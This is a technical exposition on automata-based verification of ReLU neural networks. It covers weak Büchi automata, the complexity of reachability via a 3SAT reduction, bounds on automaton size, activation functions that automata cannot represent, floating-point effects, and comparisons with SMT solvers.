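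A specification can therefore limit an input to 20 fraction digits by requiring 2²⁰·x to be an integer, but it cannot require only that the number of fraction digits be finite. If a predicate for this were added, Büchi automata could still decide the logic, since a Büchi automaton recognises the predicate and all the necessary operations exist. But the automata would no longer be guaranteed to stay weak, so general complementation would be needed again.

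### The eventually-always form

Sälzer and colleagues represent their networks with a restricted kind of nondeterministic weak automaton that they call *eventually-always*. It has no transitions from accepting to non-accepting states, so a path can move from non-accepting to accepting states at most once. An accepting run therefore reaches an accepting state and stays in accepting states forever. They remark that networks do not need the full power of weak automata.

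The restriction concerns only the form of the automaton, because every nondeterministic weak automaton has an eventually-always equivalent. To build it:

1. Keep all the states and transitions, but mark every state as non-accepting.
2. Add an accepting copy of each state that was accepting before.
3. For every transition into a formerly accepting state, add a transition with the same label to its copy.
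4. Between copies, add the transitions that connected the original accepting states.

An accepting run of the old automaton eventually stays in accepting states, and the new automaton can move to the copies at that point. Conversely, a run that stays in the copies corresponds to a run of the old automaton that stays in accepting states. The number of states at most doubles.

Neither class is closed under complementation, which is why Sälzer and colleagues build the automaton for y ≠ y′ directly. But the nine-state equality automaton would be easy to complement. It is deterministic and weak, so one can add a dead state, swap the accepting and rejecting components, and intersect the result with the well-formed words. The resulting automaton also has the eventually-always form, since a run becomes accepting only when it is past the radix point and the two numbers are certain to differ.

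By the topological theorem, a deterministic weak automaton is also enough for the symmetric difference of two networks.

### One alternation from start to finish

The smallest interesting case of surjectivity is a network that consists of a single ReLU. The sentence is

∀y. ∃x. ReLU(x) = y

which is false, because ReLU never outputs a negative number. In Bollig's form it is ¬∃y. ¬∃x. ReLU(x) = y.

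**Start.** We begin with the eleven-state automaton for y = ReLU(x), which includes the states 0, +1, −1 and "zero" of the equality automaton.

Projecting out x leaves a nondeterministic automaton that reads only y. After a plus sign on y, it has transitions for both positive and negative x. From state 0, the digit 0 leads to state 0 or +1, and the digit 1 leads to state 0 or −1.

**Close.** Nothing changes in this case, because x never needs more integer digits than y.

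Determinising the automaton with the breakpoint construction produces twelve pairs. After a plus sign, if there has been no second point or other error, every reachable set contains state 0. The automaton accepts any further digits of y from state 0, so all of these sets merge. Minimisation leaves six states: the start state, "any" and "zero" before the point, "any" and "zero" after it, and a dead state.

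| State | Letter | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| start | + | any |
| start | − | zero |
| any | 0 or 1 | any |
| zero | 0 | zero |
| zero | 1 | dead |

The point leads from the first copy of "any" or "zero" to the second, and all other letters lead to the dead state. The automaton accepts every positive y, and zero with either sign.

Swapping the accepting and non-accepting states makes the dead state accepting and the two states after the point non-accepting. The states before the point become accepting, so the automaton also accepts words without a point.

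After intersection with the well-formed words, an accepting run must read a minus sign, a point and at least one 1. The accepted words encode exactly the negative numbers, which are the outputs that no input produces.

We then project out y and test the automaton for emptiness. The search finds a lasso, with a path that reads − • 1 and a loop that reads 0. The automaton is therefore not empty, so ∃y. ¬∃x. ReLU(x) = y is true and the original sentence is false. If we keep the track of y during the search, the lasso also gives a counterexample, y = −•1000… = −½.

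For the maximum network, the same steps show instead that the sentence is true. Every y is the maximum of y and y, so the automaton accepts every well-formed word after we project out x₁ and x₂. The complement contains only words that encode nothing, so its intersection with the well-formed words is empty.

Each additional alternation requires repeating the middle steps, always starting from a minimal deterministic weak automaton. Each repetition could in principle increase the number of states exponentially. To test how often this happens, Boigelot and colleagues combined linear constraints with arbitrary coefficients into periodic sets in three dimensions, then deleted one track from each automaton and made the result deterministic. In every case, the new automaton had fewer states than the original.

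## How large the automata get and how hard the problem is

The automata method can be slow because the question is hard for every algorithm, because the smallest automaton for the network or formula has very many states, or because the procedure builds even larger automata along the way. These problems don't always occur together. For example, a network that only divides its input by a large power of 2 has a huge automaton, although questions about it are easy. Some questions have no known fast algorithm even when the network's weights are all small integers.

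### Reachability is NP-complete

Output reachability is the problem of deciding whether some permitted input has an output in a given region. It is in NP, the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a certificate that can be checked in polynomial time. Here the certificate lists, for each ReLU neuron, whether its weighted sum is at least 0 or at most 0. Every neuron is then linear, which leaves a system of linear inequalities that linear programming can solve in polynomial time.

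It is also NP-hard, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Guy Katz and co-authors proved this in 2017 by a reduction from 3SAT, and Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange later refined the proof. Sälzer and colleagues note that the problem stays NP-complete even for very shallow networks and simple specifications.

3SAT asks whether one can make a formula such as (p ∨ ¬q ∨ r) ∧ (¬p ∨ q ∨ s) true by choosing a truth value for each variable. Each bracket is a *clause* of three variables or negated variables. The reduction gives the network one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and one neuron per clause. For p ∨ ¬q ∨ r the neuron computes

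ReLU(1 − p − (1 − q) − r) = ReLU(q − p − r)

For inputs of 0 and 1, this is 1 if p = 0, q = 1 and r = 0, which are the only values that violate the clause. Otherwise it is 0. The clause neurons therefore sum to the number of violated clauses.

But the inputs are real numbers, and setting all of them to ½ makes every clause neuron 0, whatever the formula. The network must therefore also check that each input v is 0 or 1, which it can do with

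g(v) = ReLU(v − ½) + ReLU(½ − v) − ½

The function g(v) equals |v − ½| − ½, which is 0 only at v = 0 and v = 1. The network outputs g(v) for each variable, along with the sum of the clause neurons. Some input makes all these outputs 0 exactly when the formula is satisfiable. For n variables and k clauses, the network has a single hidden layer with 2n + k neurons, so it is quick to write down.

One might suspect that the difficulty lies in demanding outputs of exactly 0, but the problem is just as hard with a wide margin. Restrict the inputs to the interval from 0 to 1 and combine everything into a single output

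y = (sum of the clause neurons) − (m₁·g(v₁) + … + mₙ·g(vₙ))

where mᵢ is the number of times the i-th variable occurs in the formula. On this interval, −g(vᵢ) is the distance from vᵢ to the nearer of 0 and 1. Rounding vᵢ to that value changes each clause neuron by at most this distance for each occurrence of the variable. So y is at least the number of clauses that the rounded inputs violate, and the two are equal when all inputs are already 0 or 1. The minimum of y is therefore the smallest possible number of violated clauses, which is 0 if the formula is satisfiable and at least 1 if it is not. An algorithm that could only tell a minimum of 0 from a minimum of 1 would still solve 3SAT.

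The reduction needs as many inputs as the formula has variables. With one hidden layer and a fixed number of inputs, the number of linear regions grows only polynomially with the number of neurons, so solving a linear program for every region takes polynomial time in total.

### Universal properties and longer quantifier patterns

A property that must hold for all inputs fails exactly when a counterexample exists, so verifying it is the complement of a reachability problem. Verification is therefore in coNP, and the reduction shows that it can be as hard as any problem in that class. A classifier with the two scores y, as defined above, and ½ outputs class 1 on every input with coordinates between 0 and 1 exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. These inputs are the points within ½ of (½, …, ½) in every coordinate, so this is a local robustness property, with distance measured by the largest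 difference in any coordinate.

For the Manhattan distance, the radius can be n/2, which is just large enough to include every combination of 0s and 1s. An extra first layer then clips each input to the permitted interval by computing ReLU(v) − ReLU(v − 1). Local robustness is therefore coNP-complete for both distances.

A counterexample is a short proof that a property is violated, but most complexity theorists expect that some true properties have no short proof of any kind, because otherwise NP would equal coNP. An automaton that accepts nothing is a proof that the property holds, and it may be exponentially large.

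Finding a smallest set of features that fixes the output is probably harder still. The corresponding decision problem is whether there is a small set of features such that no change to the other features alters the output. Sälzer and colleagues cite a result that this problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, the class of problems with this ∃∀ pattern.

Linear real arithmetic allows any number of quantifier alternations. It can express every quantified Boolean formula by restricting each variable to 0 or 1, as in ∃x. ((x = 0 ∨ x = 1) ∧ …) and ∀x. ((x = 0 ∨ x = 1) ⇒ …). Deciding such formulas is the standard complete problem for PSPACE, the class of problems that algorithms can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, so linear real arithmetic is at least that hard. Fischer and Rabin proved in 1974 that some of its sentences need exponential time even if the algorithm may guess, and that linear integer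 arithmetic needs doubly exponential time. As an upper bound for the reals, Klaedtke cites a decision procedure by Ferrante and Rackoff that takes doubly exponential time. Most properties in the specification catalogue have no alternation, so these results reveal little about how hard they are to decide.

### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-hardness does not rule out algorithms that are slower than polynomial but much faster than exponential. The usual reason for ruling them out was the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the conjecture that 3SAT with n variables needs time at least 2^(δn) for some constant δ > 0. ETH implied the same kind of bound for formulas whose number of clauses is proportional to n. The reduction turns such a formula into a network with proportionally many neurons, so under ETH no algorithm could have decided reachability for all networks with h neurons in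 time 2^o(h).

In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Finer lower bounds that assume the hypothesis have therefore lost their support. NP-hardness and coNP-hardness are unaffected because they follow from the reduction alone, and whether P equals NP is still open.

The refutation does not automatically give a fast verifier either, because using a fast 3SAT algorithm requires translating the network query, including the arithmetic on its weights, into a 3SAT formula. If a network with h neurons became a formula with h² variables, the algorithm would only be guaranteed to run in 2^o(h²) time. That can be slower than trying all 2ʰ combinations of active and inactive neurons and solving a linear program for each.

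### One exponential per alternation

The obvious worst-case estimate for automata is far worse than anything above. Each switch between ∃ and ∀ requires a projection followed by a determinisation, and the subset construction can turn s states into 2ˢ. An automaton with ten states could grow to 1,024 states after one alternation and about 10³⁰⁸ after two. This bound is *non-elementary*, meaning that no fixed number of stacked exponentials covers all formulas.

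In some logics this really happens. One of them is the logic of finite sets of natural numbers that the tool MONA handles. For arithmetic, however, Klaedtke proved that the minimal weak deterministic automaton for a formula of linear real arithmetic with n symbols has at most

2^(2^(n+8))

states, however often the quantifiers alternate. This describes how fast the automata can grow and is useless as an estimate for a particular formula. For x < y, which has three symbols, it allows 2²⁰⁴⁸ states, although about ten are enough. The theorem is about formulas with addition and order but no constants, so one must spell out weights through repeated addition. A bias can become a multiple of an extra variable that one later fixes to 1, which at most roughly squares the number of states.

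The proof counts the classes of the Nerode relation, which determines when two prefixes can share a state, rather than building an automaton. Klaedtke uses Ehrenfeucht–Fraïssé games, a standard method for showing what a formula with few quantifiers cannot distinguish. Such a formula cannot distinguish two tuples of numbers that satisfy the same linear inequalities with coefficients up to some limit. Prefixes that encode such tuples can therefore share a state, though the proof must also account for the number of fraction digits.

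Each quantifier raises the limit from c to at most 4c². Starting from 1, four quantifiers give 4, 64, 16,384 and 1,073,741,824, so the limit is doubly exponential in the number of quantifiers. The number of inequalities below the limit is also doubly exponential. H inequalities in r variables divide the space into about Hʳ cells rather than 2ᴴ, so counting the cells doesn't add a third exponential. Klaedtke notes that the older technique, which compares automata with the output of symbolic quantifier elimination, gives only a triply exponential bound for the reals.

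### Integers and mixed arithmetic

For integers, that older technique is good enough. Klaedtke considers formulas with all quantifiers at the front and proves that the minimal deterministic automaton has at most

2^(n^((b+1)^(a+4)))

states, where n is the length of the formula, a the number of quantifier alternations and b the length of the longest block of equal quantifiers. If the number of quantifiers is fixed, the inner exponent is a constant and the bound is a single exponential of a polynomial. If a grows with n, it is triply exponential.

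The proof first removes the quantifiers and then bounds the size of the automaton for the resulting formula. That formula can be extremely long, but its length has little effect on the automaton's size, because the automaton keeps one running value for each distinct weighted sum and one remainder for each divisibility condition. The way "and", "or" and "not" combine the comparisons only determines which states are accepting.

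The bound is tight because short formulas can define multiplication up to an enormous limit, and multiplication is hard for automata that read the leading digits first. In decimal, 61 · 61 = 3721 has the tracks

```
a:   0 0 6 1
b:   0 0 6 1
c:   3 7 2 1
```

An automaton that checks products of two-digit numbers, reading from the most significant digit, sees the first two digits of a four-digit product before any digits of the factors. If those two digits are 37, it must remember them, because remaining columns that are correct after 37 would be wrong after 38. Every number from 10 to 98 is the first half of some such product, so each needs its own state. In general, multiplying two m-digit numbers in base r takes at least rᵐ states. Fischer and Rabin found formulas of length proportional to n that define multiplication for numbers with doubly exponentially many digits, so the automata for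 these formulas have triply exponentially many states. Klaedtke shows that nondeterminism does not help. A similar argument shows that the doubly exponential bound for the reals is tight.

For mixed arithmetic, Eisinger, in *Upper Bounds on the Automata Size*, proves a triply exponential bound, which matches the known lower bounds.

| Logic | States of the minimal deterministic automaton | Proved by |
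|---|---|---|
| Linear real arithmetic | doubly exponential | Klaedtke |
| Integers with addition and order | triply exponential | Klaedtke |
| Mixed arithmetic | triply exponential | Eisinger |

Adding the integer predicate requires only a five-state automaton, but in the worst case it costs another exponential.

### The automata built on the way

The bounds on the final automaton also limit the size of the intermediate ones, which must fit into memory too. Every subformula is itself a formula, so if the procedure minimises after each step, each new step starts from automata within the bounds. Projection adds no states, and determinisation adds at most one exponential before the next minimisation. So for linear real arithmetic, no intermediate automaton is more than triply exponential in size, however many quantifier alternations the formula has.

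Klaedtke left open whether the extra exponential can occur for integers. Durand-Gasselin and Habermehl (2012) showed in *Ehrenfeucht-Fraïssé goes elementarily automatic for structures of bounded degree* that it cannot. The ordinary step-by-step construction takes triply exponential time, even if one minimises only the automata for the simplest formulas.

They sort prefixes into classes that formulas of a given quantifier depth cannot distinguish, and show that two prefixes in the same class always lead to the same state. The critical case is a formula ∃y. ψ. Suppose u and v are in the same class for this formula. Then for any track for y added to u, one can add a track for y to v so that the two extended prefixes are in the same class for ψ, and the automaton for ψ reaches the same state on both. After the track is deleted, u and v therefore lead to the same *set* of states, which the subset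 construction turns into a single state. The new automaton thus has no more states than there are classes, which avoids the exponential jump.

This proof is for finite words. Durand-Gasselin and Habermehl named infinite words, which the reals require, as a question for further work.

If the specification is existential, the procedure can avoid determinisation for a network. The automata then stay within the bound 2^O(‖N‖) of Sälzer and colleagues, where ‖N‖ is roughly the number of bits in the weights and biases. This bound is only singly exponential, but the exponent grows with every neuron. A neuron with weights 0.33 and 0.2 has 154 live remainders, so a layer of 100 such neurons has more than 10²¹⁸ possible combinations of remainders.

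### Is exponential size unavoidable?

Sälzer and colleagues say that the exponential blow-up is unavoidable unless P = NP, because the automaton can be used to decide output reachability, which is NP-complete. If one could always build the automaton in polynomial time, it would have polynomial size, and testing it for emptiness would decide output reachability in polynomial time.

This argument rules out a fast translation. It does not rule out that small automata exist but are hard to find. It also depends on how one measures size. Sälzer and colleagues count only states, but an automaton can have few states and still be hard to test if its transitions have symbolic labels. Take any 3SAT formula and consider only the shortest encodings of 0 and 1 that end in 0s. An automaton with four states accepts exactly the satisfying assignments:

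| State | Column | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| start | plus signs only | digit |
| digit | any column of 0s and 1s that satisfies the formula | point |
| point | points only | fraction |
| fraction | 0s only | fraction |

One can write this automaton down immediately by using the formula itself as the label in the second row. Testing it for emptiness then means deciding whether any column matches the label, which is the original 3SAT problem. The argument from P ≠ NP therefore requires labels that are easy to check. Listing all columns separately would make them easy to check, but the list is exponentially long for any network with many inputs, whatever it computes. The argument is most informative for serialised encodings, which have a small alphabet.

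The live remainders give a lower bound that needs no assumption. An automaton for y = x/2ᵇ has at least 2ᵇ + 2 states after the point, although the weight takes only about b bits to write. This can be extended to several neurons. Suppose a network has k inputs and computes yᵢ = xᵢ/2ᵇ for each of them. The integer digits of the different pairs are independent, so every combination of remainders can occur right after the point. No two combinations can share a state, because a continuation that completes one would leave an error in the other. The automaton thus needs at least

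(2ᵇ + 2)ᵏ

states. For ten inputs and b = 10, that is about 1.3 · 10³⁰. The weights of this network have a total size of kb, so the bound of Sälzer and colleagues is the best possible up to the constant in the exponent. As with a single weight, this holds for nondeterministic automata as well, and it would remain true if P were equal to NP.

Yet this network has no active ReLU, and linear programming can decide any reachability question about it. Its automaton is large only because it must store digits. The 3SAT networks have only small weights, and they are hard because of the combinations of neurons. A cleverer encoding might avoid the large automaton, but the 3SAT networks would still be hard.

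### Lower bounds for particular formulas

The size of the automata for ordinary formulas often cannot be found by building them, and worst-case families do not show it either. In *How Big is the Automaton?*, Amat, Ganty and Mansutti compute lower bounds on the size without building the automaton. They use a solver to find solutions of an integer formula, cut the encodings of these solutions into prefixes and suffixes, and recombine them to find prefixes that cannot lead to the same state. These prefixes and the suffixes that separate them form a certificate that anyone can check.

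They applied this to 5,684 quantifier-free formulas from SMT-LIB, a public collection of benchmarks for logic solvers. Most of the minimal automata have more than ten thousand states, and over four hundred have millions. Most of the automata that two current tools, Amaya and Walnut, managed to build have only hundreds. The formulas are about integers and do not come from networks, but here too finding a solution is NP-complete, and the automata are large because they have to represent all solutions, while a solver only has to find some.

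The bounds also helped Amat and colleagues find several subtle bugs in Amaya, which sometimes built an automaton with fewer states than the certified minimum. This is impossible for a correct automaton.

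## Networks and functions that Büchi automata cannot represent

No Büchi automaton of any size can represent even a single neuron whose activation function is the sigmoid σ(x) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ), a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1.

### Rational inputs and outputs

*Continuous Regular Functions* (Block Gorman, Hieronymi and colleagues, 2019) calls a function f from [0, 1] to itself *regular* if some Büchi automaton accepts exactly the encodings of the pairs (x, f(x)). Chaudhuri, Sankaranarayanan and Vardi began the study of such functions in 2013.

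A regular function f maps every rational number q to a rational number. Intersecting the automaton for f with one for x = q gives an automaton that accepts only encodings of the pair (q, f(q)). Every nonempty automaton accepts some encoding of rational numbers, so f(q) is rational.

The sigmoid σ fails this test at x = 1, where its value is e/(1 + e), which is irrational because e is. Tanh also fails, since tanh(1) = (e² − 1)/(e² + 1). Softmax fails too, because its first output for the two scores x and 0 is σ(x). One can leave out a softmax at the end of a classifier, but not one in the middle of a network.

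Büchi automata cannot represent irrational weights either, since y = √2·x gives √2 for x = 1. A rational weight has only finitely many live remainders, but for √2 the remainders have the form √2·X − Y, which takes a different value for every pair of integers X and Y. Longer prefixes keep producing new remainders, each of which needs its own state. Supplying the digits of √2 on an extra track would not help, because the automaton would still have to distinguish at least 2ᵐ remainders after m digits of x. Block Gorman and colleagues note that slopes must be rational even for automata that can read a fixed infinite string in this way.

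The square function y = x² maps rationals to rationals, but we can still test it by fixing the output and checking the input. If an automaton represented the function, intersecting it with one for y = ½ would leave only x = 1/√2, which is irrational.

### Smooth functions

The activation function softsign, x/(1 + |x|), passes both tests, because it and its inverse map rationals to rationals. But it is not regular, because every differentiable regular function is affine, that is, of the form ax + b, with a and b rational, by a theorem of Block Gorman and colleagues. The theorem has a short proof for functions with a continuous derivative, such as softsign.

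*Proof.* Suppose a Büchi automaton with n states accepts exactly the encodings of the pairs (x, f(x)). The first k fraction digits of x and y pick out a square with sides of length 2⁻ᵏ. The remaining digits describe the part of the graph inside this square, magnified 2ᵏ times. The set of states the automaton can have reached determines which continuations it accepts, so at most 2ⁿ different magnified pictures are possible. In each picture with at least two points, we choose two and take the slope of the line through them. This gives a finite list of slopes, and magnification does not change a slope.

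Now take any x and any k. The first k digits of x define an interval of length 2⁻ᵏ, and finitely many squares cover the graph above it, so one of them contains at least two points. By the mean value theorem, the derivative f′ equals a slope from the list somewhere within 2⁻ᵏ of x. As k grows, these places approach x, so by continuity f′(x) is on the list too. A continuous function that takes only finitely many values on an interval is constant, so f has the same slope everywhere. ∎

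Regular functions that are merely continuous are less restricted. Block Gorman and colleagues prove that such a function is affine, with rational coefficients, around every point outside a set of total length zero. This set can be infinite. Their example is the distance from x to the Cantor set, the set left after removing the middle third of [0, 1], then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on forever. The distance function has a triangular peak above every gap, and a small automaton recognises it in base 3. No ReLU network computes it, because it has infinitely many linear pieces. *Computable classifications of continuous, transducer, and regular functions* (2020) shows that continuous regular functions always have deterministic Büchi automata. By the topological theorem, these automata can also be weak, since the graph of a continuous function is a closed set.

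A continuous function on [0, 1] with finitely many linear pieces is regular if and only if the pieces have rational coefficients. In that case, a ReLU network with rational weights computes it. The network starts with the first piece and adds a term c·ReLU(x − b) at each breakpoint b, where c is the change in slope.

Encoding x and y in different bases allows more irregular functions. With x in base 4 and y in base 2, an automaton can recognise each coordinate of the Hilbert curve, which fills a square and is not affine on any interval. Block Gorman and colleagues left open whether a differentiable function must still be affine in this setting. The test with rational inputs still applies, so automata still cannot represent sigmoid or tanh.

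### Products and attention

No Büchi automaton recognises z = x·y, because adding the constraints x = y and z = ½ would again leave only irrational solutions. Büchi automata therefore cannot represent most networks with *attention*, the central operation in transformers, the architecture behind today's language models.

In Bollig's definition, an attention head multiplies the vector at each position of a sequence by three matrices to obtain a query, a key and a value. The score of position i is the dot product of the current query with the key at i, divided by the square root of the key's dimension. Softmax turns the scores into weights pᵢ, and the output is the sum of the values weighted by the pᵢ. The dot product and the weighted sum both multiply numbers that depend on the input. Softmax also uses exponentials, and the scaling factor is irrational unless the dimension is a perfect square.

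*Hard attention* replaces softmax with a rule that selects the position with the highest score, or averages the values at the tied positions if there is a tie. This removes the exponentials, but the scores are still products of queries and keys. In some special cases, a Büchi automaton can represent the head despite these products. For example, Bollig constructs a head that finds the largest number in a sequence. Its query is always 1, so the score of each position is the number there. For a fixed sequence length, this head is piecewise linear and a Büchi automaton can represent it.

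### Decidable without an automaton

A question can be decidable even if no Büchi automaton represents the network. The table lists what happens when one adds various things to linear real arithmetic:

| Addition | Automata | Decidable |
|---|---|---|
| Other piecewise-linear functions | weak | yes |
| "x is an integer" | weak | yes |
| "x is a power of two" | weak | yes |
| Access to single digits of x | general Büchi | yes |
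| Products x·y | none | yes |
| Products and "x is an integer" | none | no |
| Products and eˣ | none | unknown |

Tarski's decision procedure handles formulas with products of real variables, and later algorithms for this take doubly exponential time. It can handle a weight of √2, because √2 can be defined as the only s with s > 0 and s·s = 2. It also decides questions about softsign networks and, for a fixed sequence length, about hard attention. Adding the integer predicate makes the logic undecidable, because it can then express all of arithmetic on the natural numbers, which is undecidable.

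Piecewise-linear functions need no new automata. Leaky ReLU, for instance, can be written as the formula (x ≤ 0 ∧ y = 0.01·x) ∨ (x > 0 ∧ y = x). A step function that jumps from 0 to 1 can be written the same way, although it is not continuous. Sälzer and colleagues note that their construction extends to piecewise-linear activations and leave open how much further it extends. The theorem on differentiable functions shows that it cannot extend to any smooth activation that isn't affine.

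Bollig sets the predicate "x is a power of two" (1, 2, 4, 8, …) as an exercise. Apart from leading zeros, the number 8 has the encodings +1000•000… and +111•111…. An automaton must therefore accept, after any leading zeros, either a single 1 followed by only 0s, or only 1s. For the number 1, these repeated 1s start directly after the radix point. A deterministic weak automaton with eight states can check this.

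Weak automata also suffice for every formula that uses the predicate "x is a power of two". The proof by Boigelot and colleagues for mixed arithmetic separates conditions on integer parts from conditions on fractional parts. The predicate can be written as "the integer part is a power of two and the fractional part is 0", which is already separated, so the rest of the proof applies unchanged. The same argument would work for any other set of integers that finite automata recognise.

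Linear arithmetic can define more sets if it has a predicate for "x has the digit d at this place", where a power of the base marks the place. One such set is the numbers with finite expansions, which weak deterministic automata cannot recognise. As Block Gorman and colleagues recall, Boigelot, Rassart and Wolper proved in 1998 that linear arithmetic with this predicate defines exactly the sets that Büchi automata recognise with this encoding.

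### Smooth activations and the exponential function

In the 1940s Tarski asked whether his result still holds if formulas may also contain eˣ. In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) proved that verifying networks with smooth activations is equivalent to this question. Bollig presents the proof for networks that can use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and the function L(x) = ln(1 + ReLU(x)).

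Translating such a network into a formula with exponentials is easy. For example, y = σ(z) is the same as y·(1 + eᶻ) = eᶻ. The other direction has to build exponentials and products out of activation functions. For r ≥ 1, the logarithm ln r is L(r − 1). For r between 0 and 1, one uses

```
σ⁻¹(r)        =  ln r − ln(1 − r)
2·tanh⁻¹(r)   =  ln(1 + r) − ln(1 − r)
L(r)          =  ln(1 + r)
```

Subtracting the second line from the first and adding the third gives ln r. The inverse functions need no extra networks, because y = σ⁻¹(r) means σ(y) = r. For the same reason, a formula that defines the logarithm also defines the exponential function. Products of positive numbers follow from r·s = e^(ln r + ln s), with separate cases for the other signs.

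Either an algorithm that could verify all such networks or a proof that none exists would therefore answer Tarski's question. According to Bollig, the answer was still unknown in April 2026. Macintyre and Wilkie showed in 1996 that the theory is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture, an open problem about exponentials and algebraic numbers, is true, so a proof of undecidability would refute that conjecture.

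The difficulty comes from exact borderline cases. If the inputs are bounded and an algorithm only has to distinguish a maximum output below 1 from one above 1.01, it can evaluate the network on a fine enough grid, using known bounds on the error and on how fast the output changes. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) makes a similar distinction for complexity. For several activations, including arctan and the Gaussian, exact verification is at least as hard as deciding whether polynomial equations and inequalities have a real solution. For sigmoid, tanh and the other smooth activations in common use, a robust version of the problem is only NP-complete.

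Automata can also help with smooth activations if one replaces the curve with a band around it. For x between 0 and 1, the sigmoid satisfies

0.5 + 0.23·x ≤ σ(x) ≤ 0.5 + 0.25·x

and an automaton can accept all pairs (x, y) between these two lines. If the resulting automaton for violations is empty, the property holds for the real sigmoid. If it isn't, the counterexample may be spurious, and one can divide the interval to make the band narrower.

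### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence of inputs. At each step, one layer computes a new hidden state from the old one and the current input, and an output layer turns the hidden state into a score. For sequences of a fixed length, copying the layer once per step gives a feed-forward network. But Bollig proves that if the hidden layer uses ReLU and the output layer uses the sigmoid, it is undecidable whether any sequence, regardless of length, has a score of at least ½. The result does not depend on the sigmoid, because σ(z) ≥ ½ exactly when z ≥ 0.

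The proof relies on storing a string of any length in one real number p. It starts with p = 0 and reads the string from left to right, replacing p with p/2 for each 0 and with ½ + p/2 for each 1. For the string 110, p becomes ½, then ¾, then ⅜, which is 0.011 in binary, so the digits after the point are the string in reverse.

Post's correspondence problem, which is undecidable, assigns two bit strings to every letter of an alphabet and asks whether some word has the same translation under both assignments. One can require every bit string to start with 1, so that different translations give different numbers. Bollig builds a probabilistic automaton, which chooses its next state at random, whose probability of accepting a word is

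½·(p₁ + 1 − p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ store the two translations. This is ½ exactly when the translations agree. To replace "exactly ½" with a threshold, one uses a second automaton with the acceptance probability q·(1 − q), where q is the first one's. It reaches ¼ only for q = ½. A recurrent network can simulate these automata by keeping the probability of each state in its hidden state.

If the hidden layer uses a step function instead, the question is decidable. Every hidden value is then 0 or 1 after the first step, so n neurons have at most 2ⁿ possible states, and the network is a finite automaton. Undecidability therefore requires hidden values of unlimited precision, but it can occur even with narrow layers. *Iterated Narrow Networks* shows that a network of width 4, applied repeatedly, has the power of a Turing machine.

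### Exact arithmetic and floating point

A network on a chip has finite precision, so a proof about the exact network need not hold for it. For example, the exact network ReLU(3x − 1) outputs 1 only for x = ⅔, which no floating-point number equals. In 32-bit floating point, the number closest to ⅔ is 11184811/2²⁴. Three times this is 2 + 2⁻²⁴, which rounds to 2, so the computed output is exactly 1.

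The difference can also be large. In exact arithmetic, the network ReLU(x + 2²⁴) − 2²⁴ outputs x for every x ≥ 0. But 32-bit floating-point numbers just above 2²⁴ are two units apart, so for any x from 0 to 1 the sum rounds to 2²⁴ and the network outputs 0. A verifier for exact arithmetic would correctly prove that the output is at least 0.6 for all x from 0.6 to 1, but the chip would output 0 for all of these inputs. The verifier would also reject the claim that the output is 0 for all x from 0 to 1, which is true on the chip.

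Even the order of additions can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0 when added from left to right, but 1 if the two large terms cancel first. Since software libraries and chips order long sums differently, the same weights can define slightly different functions on different machines. Roy and colleagues' warning about verifiers that ignore rounding therefore also applies to automata that represent networks in exact arithmetic.

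In principle, automata could represent the rounded network exactly. It has finitely many inputs, and all its inputs and outputs are rational, so a weak automaton can represent even a floating-point sigmoid or attention layer of fixed size. But without further structure, this automaton is a lookup table, and a single 32-bit input already has more than four billion possible values.

A more practical approach is to prove the property of the exact network with a margin. For robustness, the condition yⱼ < yₕ becomes yⱼ + δ ≤ yₕ, which is still linear. If rounding changes each output by less than δ/2, the network also chooses class h when it runs on the chip. For a neuron with 784 inputs between 0 and 1, and weights and a bias between −1 and 1, the standard worst-case bound on the rounding error in 32-bit arithmetic is about 0.04. Later layers can amplify this error, so a deep network may need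 a much larger margin. Properties that depend on exact equality, such as injectivity, have no such margin, so the proof has to model the rounding itself.

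## Implementations and comparison with other verifiers

Automata-based solvers for arithmetic have existed for more than twenty years, and they beat the best general-purpose solvers on some formulas with many quantifiers. The automata-based tools for neural networks are small prototypes, while other verifiers handle networks with millions of weights.

### Automata for arithmetic

Boigelot and colleagues tested LASH on sets that mix integers and reals. One of them is an endless pattern of triangles in the plane. The triangle with corners (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) repeats every two units in both directions, so the set has this definition:

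```
∃x₃, x₄, x₅, x₆. ( Int(x₅) ∧ Int(x₆)
                   ∧ x₁ = x₃ + 2·x₅ ∧ x₂ = x₄ + 2·x₆
                   ∧ 0 ≤ x₃ ∧ x₃ ≤ x₄ ∧ x₄ ≤ 1 )
```

There are infinitely many triangles, but the minimal automaton fits on part of a page. Boigelot and colleagues knew of no other tool at the time that could handle such sets. They also represented sets of integer triples with both their automata and ordinary finite-word automata, and the two kinds had similar numbers of states before and after projection. These experiments show that the automata can stay manageable in size. They don't show whether the automata are faster than the alternatives, because they report only state counts, with no running times or comparisons with other solvers.

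LIRA, a tool from 2007, is another automata-based solver for mixed integer and real arithmetic. The implicit real vector automata of Boigelot, Brusten and Degbomont represent only combinations of linear constraints on real variables, which is enough for the input-output relation of a ReLU network. They replace large parts of the automaton with a short implicit description, and each set still has a unique minimal form.

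### Where automata beat SMT solvers

SMT solvers are general-purpose programs that decide whether a logical formula about numbers and other data has a solution. Habermehl and colleagues compared three of them (Z3, cvc5 and Princess) with LASH and their own automata solver, Amaya, which handles only integers. Their main test set has 372 formulas from the verification of C programs. The other has 55 formulas about the Frobenius coin problem, which asks for the largest amount that one cannot pay with coins of two given values. With coins of 3 and 7, for example, the answer is 11. For coins of a and b, the formula is

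(∀x, y. p ≠ a·x + b·y) ∧ ∀r. ((¬∃u, v. r = a·u + b·v) ⇒ r ≤ p)

where x, y, u and v count coins. The first part says that one cannot pay p, and the second that no larger amount has this property. Each solver had 60 seconds per formula.

| Solver | Timeouts, programs (of 372) | Median time, programs | Timeouts, coins (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amaya | 17 | 0.26 s | 5 |
| Amaya without optimisations | 73 | 0.27 s | 5 |
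| LASH | 114 | 0.01 s | 9 |
| Z3 | 31 | 0.01 s | 51 |
| cvc5 | 28 | 0.02 s | 54 |
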